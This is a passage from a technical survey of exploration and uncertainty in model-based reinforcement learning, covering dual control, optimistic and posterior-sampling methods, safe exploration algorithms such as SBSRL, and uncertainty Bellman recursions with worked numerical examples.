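
Caution without probing can prevent learning altogether. One example is a linear system, $s' = s + Ga + w$, in which the effect of the action, $G$, is uncertain. The state is 1, the target is 0, and the noise $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. The controller's estimate of $G$ has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gives little indication of which direction an action will push the state. Each step provides a measurement of $G$, which is more accurate when the action is larger.

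| Action | Expected squared distance to target, without noise | Standard deviation of $G$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious (−0.1) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Probe (−1) | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Certainty-equivalent (−10) | 100 | 0.05 |

The cautious action is the best one for a single step, but it barely changes the state, and the controller learns almost nothing from it. Suppose the true effect is −1 and the noise happens to be zero. The cautious controller's next action is only −0.07, because its estimate of $G$ has moved closer to zero and is almost as uncertain as before. The probe first increases the error by pushing the state from 1 to 2, but the next cautious action removes about 96% of that error.

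*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this failure the turn-off phenomenon, citing Aoki (1967) and Bar-Shalom (1981). In this example the action is proportional to the state, so the controller starts to learn again only if noise carries the state far from the target.

A probe helps only by improving later actions, so a controller has to plan with its future knowledge to account for the benefit. Dynamic programming can do this in principle by treating the controller's beliefs as part of the state, but the number of possible beliefs makes the calculation intractable for almost any real system. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) notes that the optimal dual controller has been called "impossible" to calculate for real-world processes. Practical methods therefore use simpler rules to decide when to explore.

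*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains the classical result that probing has no value if the controller's actions can't change how uncertain its estimates will be. A linear system with known coefficients and ordinary noise meets this condition, but a GP dynamics model does not, because its variance depends on which states and actions the agent has tried.

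Even when actions affect learning, probing may do more harm than good. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies a one-dimensional system with a large unknown parameter and evaluates each controller by its worst-case performance. The optimal controller never probes, because the unknown dynamics amplify a probe one step before the controller can use what it learned. The setting is narrow, but the result is a good reason not to assume that more exploration is always better.

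### When expected cost favours uncertainty

Minimising an expected cost can make an agent seek uncertainty without any extra term. PILCO's saturating cost, which levels off at 1 far from the target, has this effect. In one dimension, for a Gaussian prediction centred at distance $m$ from the target with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = 1 - \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma_c^2 + \sigma^2)}\right)$$

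where $\sigma_c$ is the width of the low-cost region. With $\sigma_c = 0.25$ metres, as in the cart-pole task, a narrow and a wide prediction compare as follows:

| Distance of the mean from the target | Expected cost, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Expected cost, $\sigma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 m | 0.13 | 0.48 |

As in the earlier example with this cost, spread lowers the expected cost far from the target and raises it close to the target. Differentiating the formula shows that the switch happens at $m = \sigma_c$. Beyond that distance, the expected cost falls as spread increases until $\sigma^2 = m^2 - \sigma_c^2$, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.43 at half a metre.

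Early in learning, when every policy leaves the pendulum far from upright, PILCO favors policies with uncertain results. Once it can reach the target, it favors policies with predictable results. Deisenroth and colleagues describe this as a natural trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

The effect is convenient but crude. The formula has no term for the value of information, and it uses the total spread of the prediction, so environmental noise attracts the agent as much as lack of data does. With a squared-distance cost, the same algorithm would avoid spread everywhere. The saturating cost also does not protect against accidents, since it assigns about the same cost to a cart that crashes ten metres away as to one that stops harmlessly at one metre.

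### Optimism within the confidence band

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, classify PILCO as greedy because it maximises performance averaged over the plausible models. They propose an optimistic rule instead. The agent looks for the policy that would do best if the dynamics were as favourable as the confidence band allows:

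$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{\eta}\ J(\tilde f, \pi), \qquad \tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and $\eta$ takes values between −1 and 1 for each component of the state. If the optimistic policy works, the agent gets a high reward. Otherwise, the agent collects data where its predictions were too optimistic, which narrows the band there.

Searching over every function in the band would be intractable, so the algorithm, H-UCRL, treats $\eta$ as an additional control input. For the toy car from earlier sections, an ordinary planner chooses one number per step, the drive input. H-UCRL chooses three, because it also picks where in their bands the next position and velocity will fall. Any standard planner can solve this larger problem. The car then executes only the drive input.

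Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL on a simulated pendulum, with a reward only near the upright position and a penalty for using the motor. Without the penalty, all the exploration methods solved the task. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. The greedy agent left the motor off because the certain penalty for using it outweighed the average predicted benefit. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, although here the cause is a penalty on effort.

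Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks with quadratic rewards. That fits the earlier result that naive exploration is enough for linear systems with quadratic costs. When the researchers gave one of these arms a sparse reward, H-UCRL did better again, especially with large action penalties.

### Sampling one model

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one complete dynamics function from the posterior at the start of each episode. The agent computes the best policy for that function, follows it for the whole episode, and updates the posterior with the new data. The sampled functions vary a lot where data are scarce, so the agent follows different policies in different episodes. As it collects more data there, the samples agree more closely and its policy changes less between episodes.

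Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, prove that this method's regret grows no faster than

$$H\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Regret here is the reward lost relative to the optimal policy. $T$ is the total number of steps, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\gamma_T$ is the expected information gain, which measures how much the data reveal about the dynamics. If $\gamma_T$ stayed constant, four times as many steps would only double the bound on total regret, so the bound on the average loss per step would halve.

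The new bound improves mainly in its dependence on the episode length $H$ and the information gain $\gamma_T$. The H-UCRL bound raises the information gain to the power $(H+1)/2$. With 25-step episodes and an information gain of 10, that factor is $10^{13}$, compared with about 3 in the new bound. The two bounds aren't strictly comparable, because the H-UCRL bound holds for every function with a bounded norm, while the new one holds on average over functions drawn from the prior.

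Flynn and colleagues also address a problem that some earlier proofs assumed would not arise. Gaussian noise can in principle push the state arbitrarily far, and over an unbounded space the maximum information gain can grow in proportion to $T$, which would make a bound that depends on it useless. They prove that, with high probability, the visited states stay in a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with $T$.

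The theorem assumes that the prior is correct and that the agent can find the exact optimal policy for each sampled function. Flynn and colleagues note that posterior sampling usually outperforms optimistic methods, but Curi and colleagues found that it did worse than H-UCRL in their experiments. They argue that a five-network ensemble is too small to approximate a posterior. One network may make optimistic predictions about the first half of a manoeuvre and another about the second half, so no single network predicts that the whole manoeuvre will work. H-UCRL can combine the two predictions because it needs only well-calibrated one-step bands.

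### Rewarding visits to uncertain states

The simplest rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. COMBRL, which Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, propose for systems that evolve continuously in time, maximises the integral over the episode of

$$\frac{r(s,a) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s,a)\|}{1+\lambda}$$

Apart from the scaling, this is the penalised reward from the previous section with a negative risk coefficient, $\kappa = -\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent is greedy. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the agent ignores the task and tries to learn the dynamics everywhere, which is useful if the tasks come later.

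COMBRL can plan with the posterior mean and needs no extra control inputs, so it scales to larger systems than H-UCRL. Its regret is proven to be sublinear, which means that the average regret per episode tends to zero. In practice, the user has to choose $\lambda$, for example by starting high and lowering it during training. The bonus also rewards uncertainty unrelated to the task, so an agent with a large bonus visits unfamiliar states even when they could not lead to high reward, which an optimistic agent would not do.

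### Why none of these rules is safe

All three rules can choose an action because its result is unknown. In the earlier two-action example, the position should be as low as possible and must stay below 1.0. Action A has a predicted position of 0.5 and a sigma of 0.1. Action B has a predicted position of 0.4 and a sigma of 0.6, so it has a 16% chance of crossing the limit.

With a two-sigma band, the best case is 0.3 for A and −0.8 for B, so the optimistic agent picks B. An uncertainty bonus of any size also favours B. Posterior sampling picks B about 57% of the time, which makes the overall chance of crossing about 9%.

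Checking the limit in the sampled model would hardly help, because a sample that makes B look better than A almost always puts B below the limit too. The check has to cover outcomes worse than the sampled one.

### Safe states, and ways in and out

Safe exploration uses the variance separately for safety and for exploration. The agent is pessimistic about safety, so it considers only behaviour that is safe under every plausible model. Within that set, it goes where the variance is high. New data shrink the confidence band and rule out some models, which usually lets more behaviour pass the safety test.

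Early methods applied this to a safety function that the agent has to learn, such as how steep the ground is at each point on a map. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field developed. SafeOpt, covered in the section on calibration, can test any setting that looks safe. SafeMDP adapted it for robots, which have to travel to a place before they can measure it. A later method, GoOSE, explores only as far as necessary to reach a goal.

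Travel makes safety harder, and Shinde and colleagues require three things of a state before the robot may visit it:

- The state itself must be safe.
- The robot must have a guaranteed way back to the starting region through safe states.
- The robot must be able to get there without leaving the states that meet the first two conditions.

For a rover, the flat floor of a crater meets the first condition but fails the second if the walls are too steep to climb. A flat plateau behind a cliff fails the third. Shinde and colleagues criticise SafeMDP and GoOSE for not properly accounting for random transitions, such as a rover skidding on sand. Their own method does, but it assumes the robot knows the probability of each outcome, which an agent still learning its dynamics doesn't.

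### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning step by step

The method of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, is for this harder case. The agent learns over repeated episodes of $T$ steps. Each episode has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit $d$ in every episode, including the first. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws $M$ dynamics functions from the GP prior and keeps them throughout learning.
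2. Before each episode, it clips every function to the confidence bands from all the data so far. A function that strays outside a band moves to the band's edge.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under the posterior mean, subject to two constraints. The expected cost must be at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under every one of the $M$ functions, where $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin. The expected sum of sigmas along the predicted path must also reach a minimum.
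4. It runs this policy for one episode and updates the GP.
5. When no safe policy can reach the minimum uncertainty, it stops exploring, drops that constraint and returns the best safe policy.

The minimum in step 3 replaces an exploration bonus. If the policy with the highest reward already visits uncertain states, the constraint has no effect and the agent pursues the reward. The agent can sensibly stop exploring when no safe policy meets the minimum, because it then has little left to learn from any of them.

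Like the proof for sampled functions inside MPC, the safety proof requires at least one of the $M$ functions to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference. For $n_s$ state components, an RKHS norm of at most $B$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of functions must satisfy

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-n_s(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)}$$

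where $e^{-\phi}$ is the probability that a function drawn from a zero-mean prior stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. Suppose this probability is 5%, $B$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A system with two state components then needs about 65,000 functions, and one with four needs about 1.4 billion.

Even these figures are optimistic, because $\zeta$ must be smaller than $\sigma_w \Delta/(\sqrt{n_s}\,T^2 C_{\max})$, where $\sigma_w$ is the noise standard deviation, $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and $\Delta$ is how far below the limit the initial safe policy stays. With $T = 100$ steps, $n_s = 2$ state components, $\sigma_w = 0.1$, and $\Delta = C_{\max} = 1$, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000007. Random functions that match the truth this closely are extremely rare.

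If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ every policy the agent runs meets the cost limit. With the same probability, the agent stops after a finite number of episodes, and its final policy is within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best policy it could have reached safely. The number of episodes grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples it.

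The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so if a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that crashes in one run out of 20 would count as safe.

### How SBSRL performed

The researchers tested the GP version on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its angular speed and swinging up a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position. They used 30 sampled functions and five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on both tasks and ended with near-optimal returns. A version that applied the constraint only to the posterior mean exceeded the limit on both tasks.

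The main comparison was with ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that also uses only policies estimated to be safe, but starts with a pure exploration phase that ignores the reward. On the pendulum, with three or five episodes of pure exploration, ActSafe took longer than SBSRL to reach a good policy. It also needed a larger safety margin with the same number of samples.

These comparisons didn't use the sampling method from the theorem. For speed, and to match ActSafe, the researchers drew a new model error at every time step, which can badly understate how far errors accumulate, as the section on multi-step prediction explained. They compared the alternatives separately:

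| How SBSRL samples the dynamics | Final return, pendulum | Final return, cart-pole | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, kept throughout | −190.3 | −274.8 | None |
| New functions from the posterior each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | Small ones on cart-pole |
| New error at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | None |

The differences are small, so the shortcut did no visible harm in these experiments. But 30 functions are far too few for the guarantee to apply, and the planner only penalised constraint violations instead of forbidding them. The experiments are therefore evidence that the approach works on these tasks, but they do not test the theorem's probabilities.

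For larger systems, the researchers replaced the GP with five neural networks and required the cost limit to hold under each one. They tested this version on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes and three seeds, the car stayed within the limit and improved on its starting policy. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

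Simulated experiments compared SBSRL with SOOPER and MBPO on five tasks, with 25 runs of each. SBSRL met the safety limits throughout and earned more reward than SOOPER, a recent safe method. MBPO, which has no safety margin for uncertainty, broke the limits on some tasks. On cart-pole, a larger ensemble left a wider safety margin and slightly reduced performance.

### Exploring without resets

SBSRL resets the robot at the start of each episode, which often means someone has to carry it back to its starting position. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) remove the need for these resets in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their agent considers only plans that respect the limits and end in a known safe region under every plausible model. Among these plans, it picks one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models.

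The agent may miss that state, because the optimistic model is probably wrong, but it learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the optimistic one, the agent gets its measurement from the uncertain state. If the paths diverge, the difference reveals an error in the model. Prajapat and colleagues use this argument to prove that the agent learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, though the noise sets a lower limit on the error. In a more efficient version, the agent learns only as much as the task requires. It always keeps a way back to the safe region but doesn't have to return.

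### Safe exploration in process control

Industrial plants often have a usable approximate model, which makes safe exploration easier. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known linear model with a stabilising controller and uses a GP to learn the remaining error. At each step, the method picks the action closest to the linear controller's that still makes a Lyapunov function decrease in the worst case within the GP's uncertainty band. It checks only one step ahead, so uncertainty doesn't build up along a plan.

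In a simulation of three connected water tanks, the levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One tank fell to 44.8% without the safety check, but the researchers recorded no violations in five rounds of learning with it. On a simpler two-dimensional system, the certified safe set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds, again without violations.

The calibration figures make the second result less reassuring. In the first three rounds, when the agent had the least data, the GP's nominal 95% bands covered only 37% of the test points, so the safety certificate had little basis. Coverage reached 100% from the fourth round. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that an underestimated variance can make the safe set too large, and they recommend checking and correcting the variance before relying on the certificate. The lack of violations in the early rounds is probably due more to the stabilising linear controller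 and the cautious one-step check than to the stated probability.

### What the agent must know at the start

Every method here with a safety guarantee needs a safe starting point, because otherwise there is no basis for treating the agent's first action as safe. SBSRL requires a policy that meets the cost limit, with a margin, under every model the prior allows. The race car's starting policy was trained on 25,000 real transitions that the researchers had recorded with a safe but suboptimal policy. Even the simulated cart-pole needed an initial data set. Shinde and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues assume a region in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, and Tonini and colleagues assume the linear controller.

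The agent also has to assume that the unknown function is regular, because a reading at one point limits what can happen nearby only if the function can't change too fast. The GP methods express this assumption through the bound $B$ on the RKHS norm, and $B$ is difficult to choose, as discussed in the section on calibration.

### Safe behaviour that the agent never finds

Suppose a robot car comes to a ditch. Below 2 metres per second it can stop at the edge, above 6 it clears the ditch, and at any speed in between it falls in. An agent that starts slowly and gradually increases its speed would have to pass through the dangerous range before it could jump safely.

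The theorems for SBSRL and for exploration without resets therefore compare the agent only with policies it can reach from its starting policy through an unbroken series of safe policies. The series must also keep some distance from the limits, so the agent may miss a good policy if every series leading to it passes too close to them. With an accurate enough model, the agent might extrapolate from slow driving and certify the jump without testing the speeds in between, but the theorems don't guarantee this. In most cases an engineer would have to provide the jump as a second starting policy, perhaps after testing it in a simulator.

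## From uncertainty about the dynamics to uncertainty about value

Most of the methods so far measure uncertainty about the next state or a predicted path. An agent choosing between policies also needs to know how uncertain it is about the total reward each policy will earn. These uncertainties can be very different, because large uncertainty about the next state is harmless if all the states the agent might reach are equally good, while a small uncertainty matters a great deal at the edge of a cliff.

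The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ is its expected total future reward. This value, $V^P(s)$, depends on the transition function $P$, so a posterior over dynamics gives a posterior over values. The agent could sample many transition functions, compute the policy's value under each, and measure the variance of these values. This is accurate with enough samples, but every sample requires a complete policy evaluation. A recursion like the Bellman equation might give the variance with less computation.

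### Why one-step variances don't simply add

Suppose a robot must get through two doors to earn a reward of 1. It has one try at each, and the episode ends if it fails. It gets through the first door with unknown probability $q$ and the second with unknown probability $p$. The robot's posterior for each probability is Beta(2,2), the same posterior it would have if it started with a uniform prior and saw one success and one failure. This distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05.

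Without discounting, the value at the start is $qp$. Adding the variances of $q$ and $p$ gives 0.10, but the variance of $qp$ is only 0.0275. The sum is too large because the second door matters only if the robot gets through the first. If $q$ is close to zero, the robot's uncertainty about $p$ hardly affects the value. In general, an error early in a rollout changes which states the agent visits later, and therefore which later errors affect the value.

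### One unknown probability

At the second door, the next value is either 1 or 0. The robot's average prediction is 50% for each, so the total variance of the next value is 0.25. Even if the robot knew $p$ exactly, chance would leave a variance of $p(1-p)$, which averages 0.20 over the posterior. The remaining 0.05 is epistemic, and it equals the variance of $p$, because the expected next value for a given $p$ is $p$.

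After another 100 tries, half of them successful, the total variance would still be 0.25, but the epistemic part would be only 0.002.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the value at the second door is $0.9p$. Its mean is 0.45 and its variance is $0.9^2 \times 0.05 = 0.0405$. The discount factor is squared because variance is in squared units.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give a recursion for an upper bound on the posterior variance of value. With the squared discount that they add in their practical algorithm, it is

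$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

Here $\bar P$ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. The second term carries back the uncertainty of later states, weighted by how likely the agent is to reach them. The first term is the local uncertainty,

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}[\bar r(s,a)] + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[P(s'\mid s,a)]}{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

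where $\bar r$ is the unknown mean reward and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest value any state could have. The theorem assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode and that mean rewards lie in a known range. The proof also needs the transition probabilities at one state to be independent of the values that follow.

The equation adds variances, whereas many older exploration methods add a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at each step. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single reward of variance $\sigma^2$ with a chain of 10 independent rewards, each with variance $\sigma^2/10$. After the same number of tries, both options are equally uncertain. Adding standard deviations makes the chain look $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as it is, so the agent has to try it ten times as often before the two bonuses match. Adding standard deviations would be right if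 the errors along the chain were perfectly correlated, as they can be when a model has a persistent error.

This local term is simple, but it gives a loose bound. At the second door, success and failure each contribute $0.05/0.5$, so with $Q_{\max} = 1$ the local uncertainty is 0.20, while the true variance is 0.0405.

### An exact recursion

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that makes the recursion exact. The posterior variance of value, $U(s)$, satisfies

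$$U(s) = \gamma^2\left(u(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\left[U(s')\right]\right)$$

$$u(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}\left[\bar V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_P\left[\mathrm{Var}_P\left[V^P(s')\right]\right]$$

where $\bar V$ is the posterior mean value. The subscript $\bar P$ marks an average or variance over the policy's actions and the next states, with the posterior mean dynamics. The local term does the same subtraction as the one-door example. It takes the total variance of the next value under the average dynamics and removes the average variance due to chance. If the agent is also learning the rewards, their variance adds a further term.

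This result assumes that the agent never revisits a state within an episode and that the transition probabilities of different state-action pairs are independent under the agent's posterior. Together, these assumptions make the probability of reaching a state independent of that state's value, so the proof can replace the average of their product with the product of their averages.

At the first door, the mean next value is 0.45 after success and 0 after failure.

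1. The total variance is $0.25 \times 0.45^2 = 0.0506$.
2. The average variance due to chance is $0.20 \times (0.45^2 + 0.0405) = 0.0486$. The extra 0.0405 appears because the second door's value is itself uncertain.
3. The local term is the difference, 0.0020.
4. The robot reaches the second door with average probability 0.5, so the variance carried back is $0.5 \times 0.0405 = 0.0203$.
5. The sum, multiplied by $0.9^2$, is 0.0180.

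Calculating the variance of $0.81\,qp$ directly gives the same number.

An earlier recursion by Zhou, Li and Wang (2020) lies between the two. As Luis and colleagues restate it, the recursion's local term is the posterior variance of the expected mean value at the next state.

| Recursion | Variance at the second door | Variance at the first door |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0405 | 0.0180 |
| Zhou, Li and Wang | 0.0405 | 0.0246 |
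| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 0.200 | 0.281 |

The value at the first door lies between 0 and 0.81, so its variance can't exceed 0.164 for any posterior. The oldest bound is therefore uninformative here. The middle bound is 36% too high, about the same as in a four-state example in the paper.

The exact local term can be negative. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, whose values are independent and each have a variance of 1. Without discounting, the value before the toss is the average of the two values, so its variance is 0.5. The recursion averages the two variances, which gives 1, so the local term must be −0.5. The recursion of Zhou, Li and Wang has no such correction and gives a variance of 1.

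### Repeated states and shared errors

Real tasks usually violate both assumptions. Suppose a robot can keep trying one door until it opens, each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability $p$, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of this task is $0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$, which has a posterior variance of 0.0128 under Beta(2,2).

Luis and colleagues point out that a task with a finite horizon can always satisfy the assumption of no repeated states if the state includes the time step. The door at step 1 and the door at step 2 then count as different states, but they are still the same door, so their probabilities are identical, which violates the assumption that they are independent. If the posterior treats every attempt as a new unknown, the exact recursion gives a variance of 0.0018, about a seventh of the true figure.

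Errors that nearby states share cause the same problem even when no state is visited twice. In the two-door example, suppose both doors have the same stiff hinge, so $q = p$. The value is then $0.81p^2$, and its variance is 0.0347. A recursion that assumes independence still gives 0.0180, and even Zhou, Li and Wang's upper bound is only 0.0246. The recursion also gives a mean value of 0.20 instead of the correct 0.24.

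The dynamics models in earlier sections usually make errors that are correlated across states. A GP can learn from few data because its kernel correlates errors at nearby inputs, and a neural network uses the same weights for every state. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that function approximation breaks the independence assumption and that the recursion can then return negative variances. They clip the local term from below, usually at zero, which prevents negative variances but still ignores the correlations.

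### A Gaussian process on the value function

The agent can also put a GP directly on the value function, without modelling the dynamics. *Bayes Meets Bellman* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2003) introduced this approach as GP temporal differences, but its model was strictly correct only for deterministic transitions. *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2005) extended the model to random transitions.

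The method treats each observed reward as a noisy measurement of the difference between two unknown values:

$$r_i = V(x_i) - \gamma V(x_{i+1}) + N_i$$

Let $H$ be the matrix that takes these differences, with 1 and $-\gamma$ next to each other in each row. Let $K$ contain the kernel values between visited states and $\Sigma$ the noise covariances. The posterior is then

$$\hat v(x) = k_*^\top H^\top(HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1} r$$

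$$\mathrm{Var}[V(x)] = k(x,x) - k_*^\top H^\top(HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1}H\,k_*$$

If two states have unrelated values with a prior variance of 1, observing one almost noise-free reward on the transition between them lowers the variances to 0.45 and 0.55 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The reward fixes only the discounted difference between the two values, so neither is known well yet. Once an episode ends in a state of known value, these differences link the value of every earlier state in the episode to that known value.

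As in ordinary GP regression, the variance depends on which states the agent visited but not on the rewards it received there. It measures uncertainty about the value of the policy that produced the data, assuming that the kernel describes how smoothly value varies. This assumption is often harder to defend than the assumption that the dynamics are smooth. For example, two positions on either side of a thin wall can have nearly the same dynamics but very different values.

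Engel and colleagues show that, for complete episodes, their 2005 model is equivalent to GP regression on the total discounted reward observed from each state, with independent noise. But totals from the same episode share their later rewards, so their noise isn't independent, and assuming it is can make the posterior variance too small. Suppose a robot passes through 20 nearly identical states and then wins or loses on a coin flip. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, treating the 20 totals as independent measurements gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.11, whereas the single flip justifies about 0.45.

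Other researchers combined a GP value function with a dynamics model. Kuss and Rasmussen (2003), in *Gaussian Processes in Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the value function in closed form and speculated that GPs could capture whole distributions over future value. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Peters (2009), in *Gaussian process dynamic programming*, developed an algorithm that works backwards from the final step:

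1. It chooses a finite set of support states and actions.
2. For each pair, it adds the immediate cost to the discounted value at the predicted next state.
3. At each support state, it fits a GP over actions and finds the action with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It fits a new value GP to the resulting costs and moves one step back.

In step 2, the algorithm uses only the mean of the later value GP. If sigma is 0.3 at the next state, the algorithm discards it and uses the result as an ordinary measurement in the next fit. The final variance therefore mostly shows how well the support points cover the state space. It can be small even when errors have accumulated through every step of the recursion. The algorithm still solved a pendulum swing-up task, and a version for unknown dynamics used Bayesian active learning to explore.

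### Uncertainty about the update rule

Many methods without a dynamics model estimate value by bootstrapping, training the value model on targets that contain its own current predictions. The target for a transition is $r + \gamma\hat Q(s',a')$, where $\hat Q$ is the current estimate. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that a posterior fitted to such targets describes the result of applying the Bellman update once to $\hat Q$, not the value itself.

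Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is 10. If the current estimate is 0, every target is 1. After a thousand transitions, the posterior will be tightly concentrated on 1, which is the correct result of one update but far below the true value.

Further updates move the estimate to 10, but the variance can remain wrong. If the reward has an unknown mean and noise with a standard deviation of 1, then after 100 measurements the uncertainty about the mean, as a standard deviation, is 0.1. The value is the mean reward divided by $1-\gamma = 0.1$, so the uncertainty about the value is 1.0. Regression on the bootstrapped targets still gives 0.1 because it treats the next value as known.

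Fellows and colleagues keep bootstrapping but model the uncertainty about the update explicitly. They prove that, with more data, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman update, or on the closest one the model can represent. The agent can then look for a value function consistent with the average update. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this idea learned continuous control tasks on which soft actor-critic, a standard method, failed because it explored too little.

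The objection applies to Gaussian process dynamic programming, which passes back only the mean of the later value. GP temporal differences largely avoids it, because it treats both values in each equation as unknowns in the same regression. An agent with a posterior over dynamics can also avoid it by solving the complete Bellman equation separately for each sampled model.

### Exploring with value uncertainty

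An agent can use the variance $U$ to choose a policy that maximises

$$\bar Q + \lambda\sqrt{U}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean estimated value. A positive $\lambda$ makes the agent explore, and a negative one makes it cautious.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested their recursion on 57 Atari games, using the estimated variance to explore by sampling action values. This sampling replaced the random exploration in DQN, a standard deep learning agent, and they left the rest of the agent unchanged. The median score rose from 79% to 126% of an expert human's, and the number of games above human level rose from 21 to 35. They describe the method as a heuristic because Atari games contain repeated states, the policy changes during learning, and a neural network only approximates the recursion.

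Luis and colleagues first tested the exact recursion on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the far corner, which the agent reaches by going right every time. On a 30-by-30 grid, random actions succeed less than once in 500 million episodes. Over 1,000 episodes and five seeds, the exact recursion had lower regret at every grid size than Zhou, Li and Wang's bound, posterior sampling, and the variance computed directly from five sampled value functions.

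It also had the lowest regret in a seven-room maze, where the agent can revisit states. Luis and colleagues attribute the direct variance's poor result there to its larger estimates, which made the agent explore for longer. But those estimates may have been closer to the truth, because sampling whole models doesn't require the two assumptions. The example of the door that the robot can try repeatedly shows how much the recursion can underestimate the variance when those assumptions don't hold. Low regret is good evidence that a signal guides exploration well, but little evidence that it is well calibrated.

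On a noisy pendulum with sparse rewards and a penalty for using the motor, the exact recursion was the most reliable method overall. An agent that averaged over the ensemble, with no bonus for uncertainty, was also competitive.

For larger tasks, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) changed the method in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They trained one critic, a neural network that estimates value, for each dynamics model in an ensemble. They found that the local uncertainty of the average critic was often only about 0.001, too small for another network to learn from easily, so they replaced it with the variance among the critics and passed that through the recursion.

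This gives a stronger signal but counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, because each critic's value already accounts for all future rewards. If the critics' variance were the same everywhere and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the recursion would return 49 times that variance, or seven times the standard deviation. The resulting agent, QU-SAC, beat the alternatives on four of six sparse-reward control tasks after 500 episodes, which is better evidence for a strong exploration bonus than for the exact theory.

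### Avoiding uncertain values offline

The same agent becomes cautious with $\lambda = -1$. Luis and colleagues tested this on 12 D4RL data sets from simulated robots, with five seeds each. They also tried a common safeguard against inflated values, which trains two critics per dynamics model and uses the lower estimate. The average scores were:

| How the agent uses uncertainty | One critic per model | Lower of two critics per model |
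|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Penalty on each predicted reward (MOPO) | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Variance among critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Variance among critics, passed through the recursion | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic per model, the recursion helped a lot, raising the score on the medium Hopper data from 41.4 to 104.7. With two critics, the agent that ignored uncertainty did just as well on average. The uncertainty penalty and the second critic seem to be two ways to solve the same problem, which fits Sims and colleagues' finding that inflated value estimates cause many offline failures. Luis and colleagues suggest that a smaller penalty would work better with two critics, since using two already makes the value estimates cautious. CBOP, an older method that estimates uncertainty directly in the value predictions, averaged 79.3.

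### Newer work

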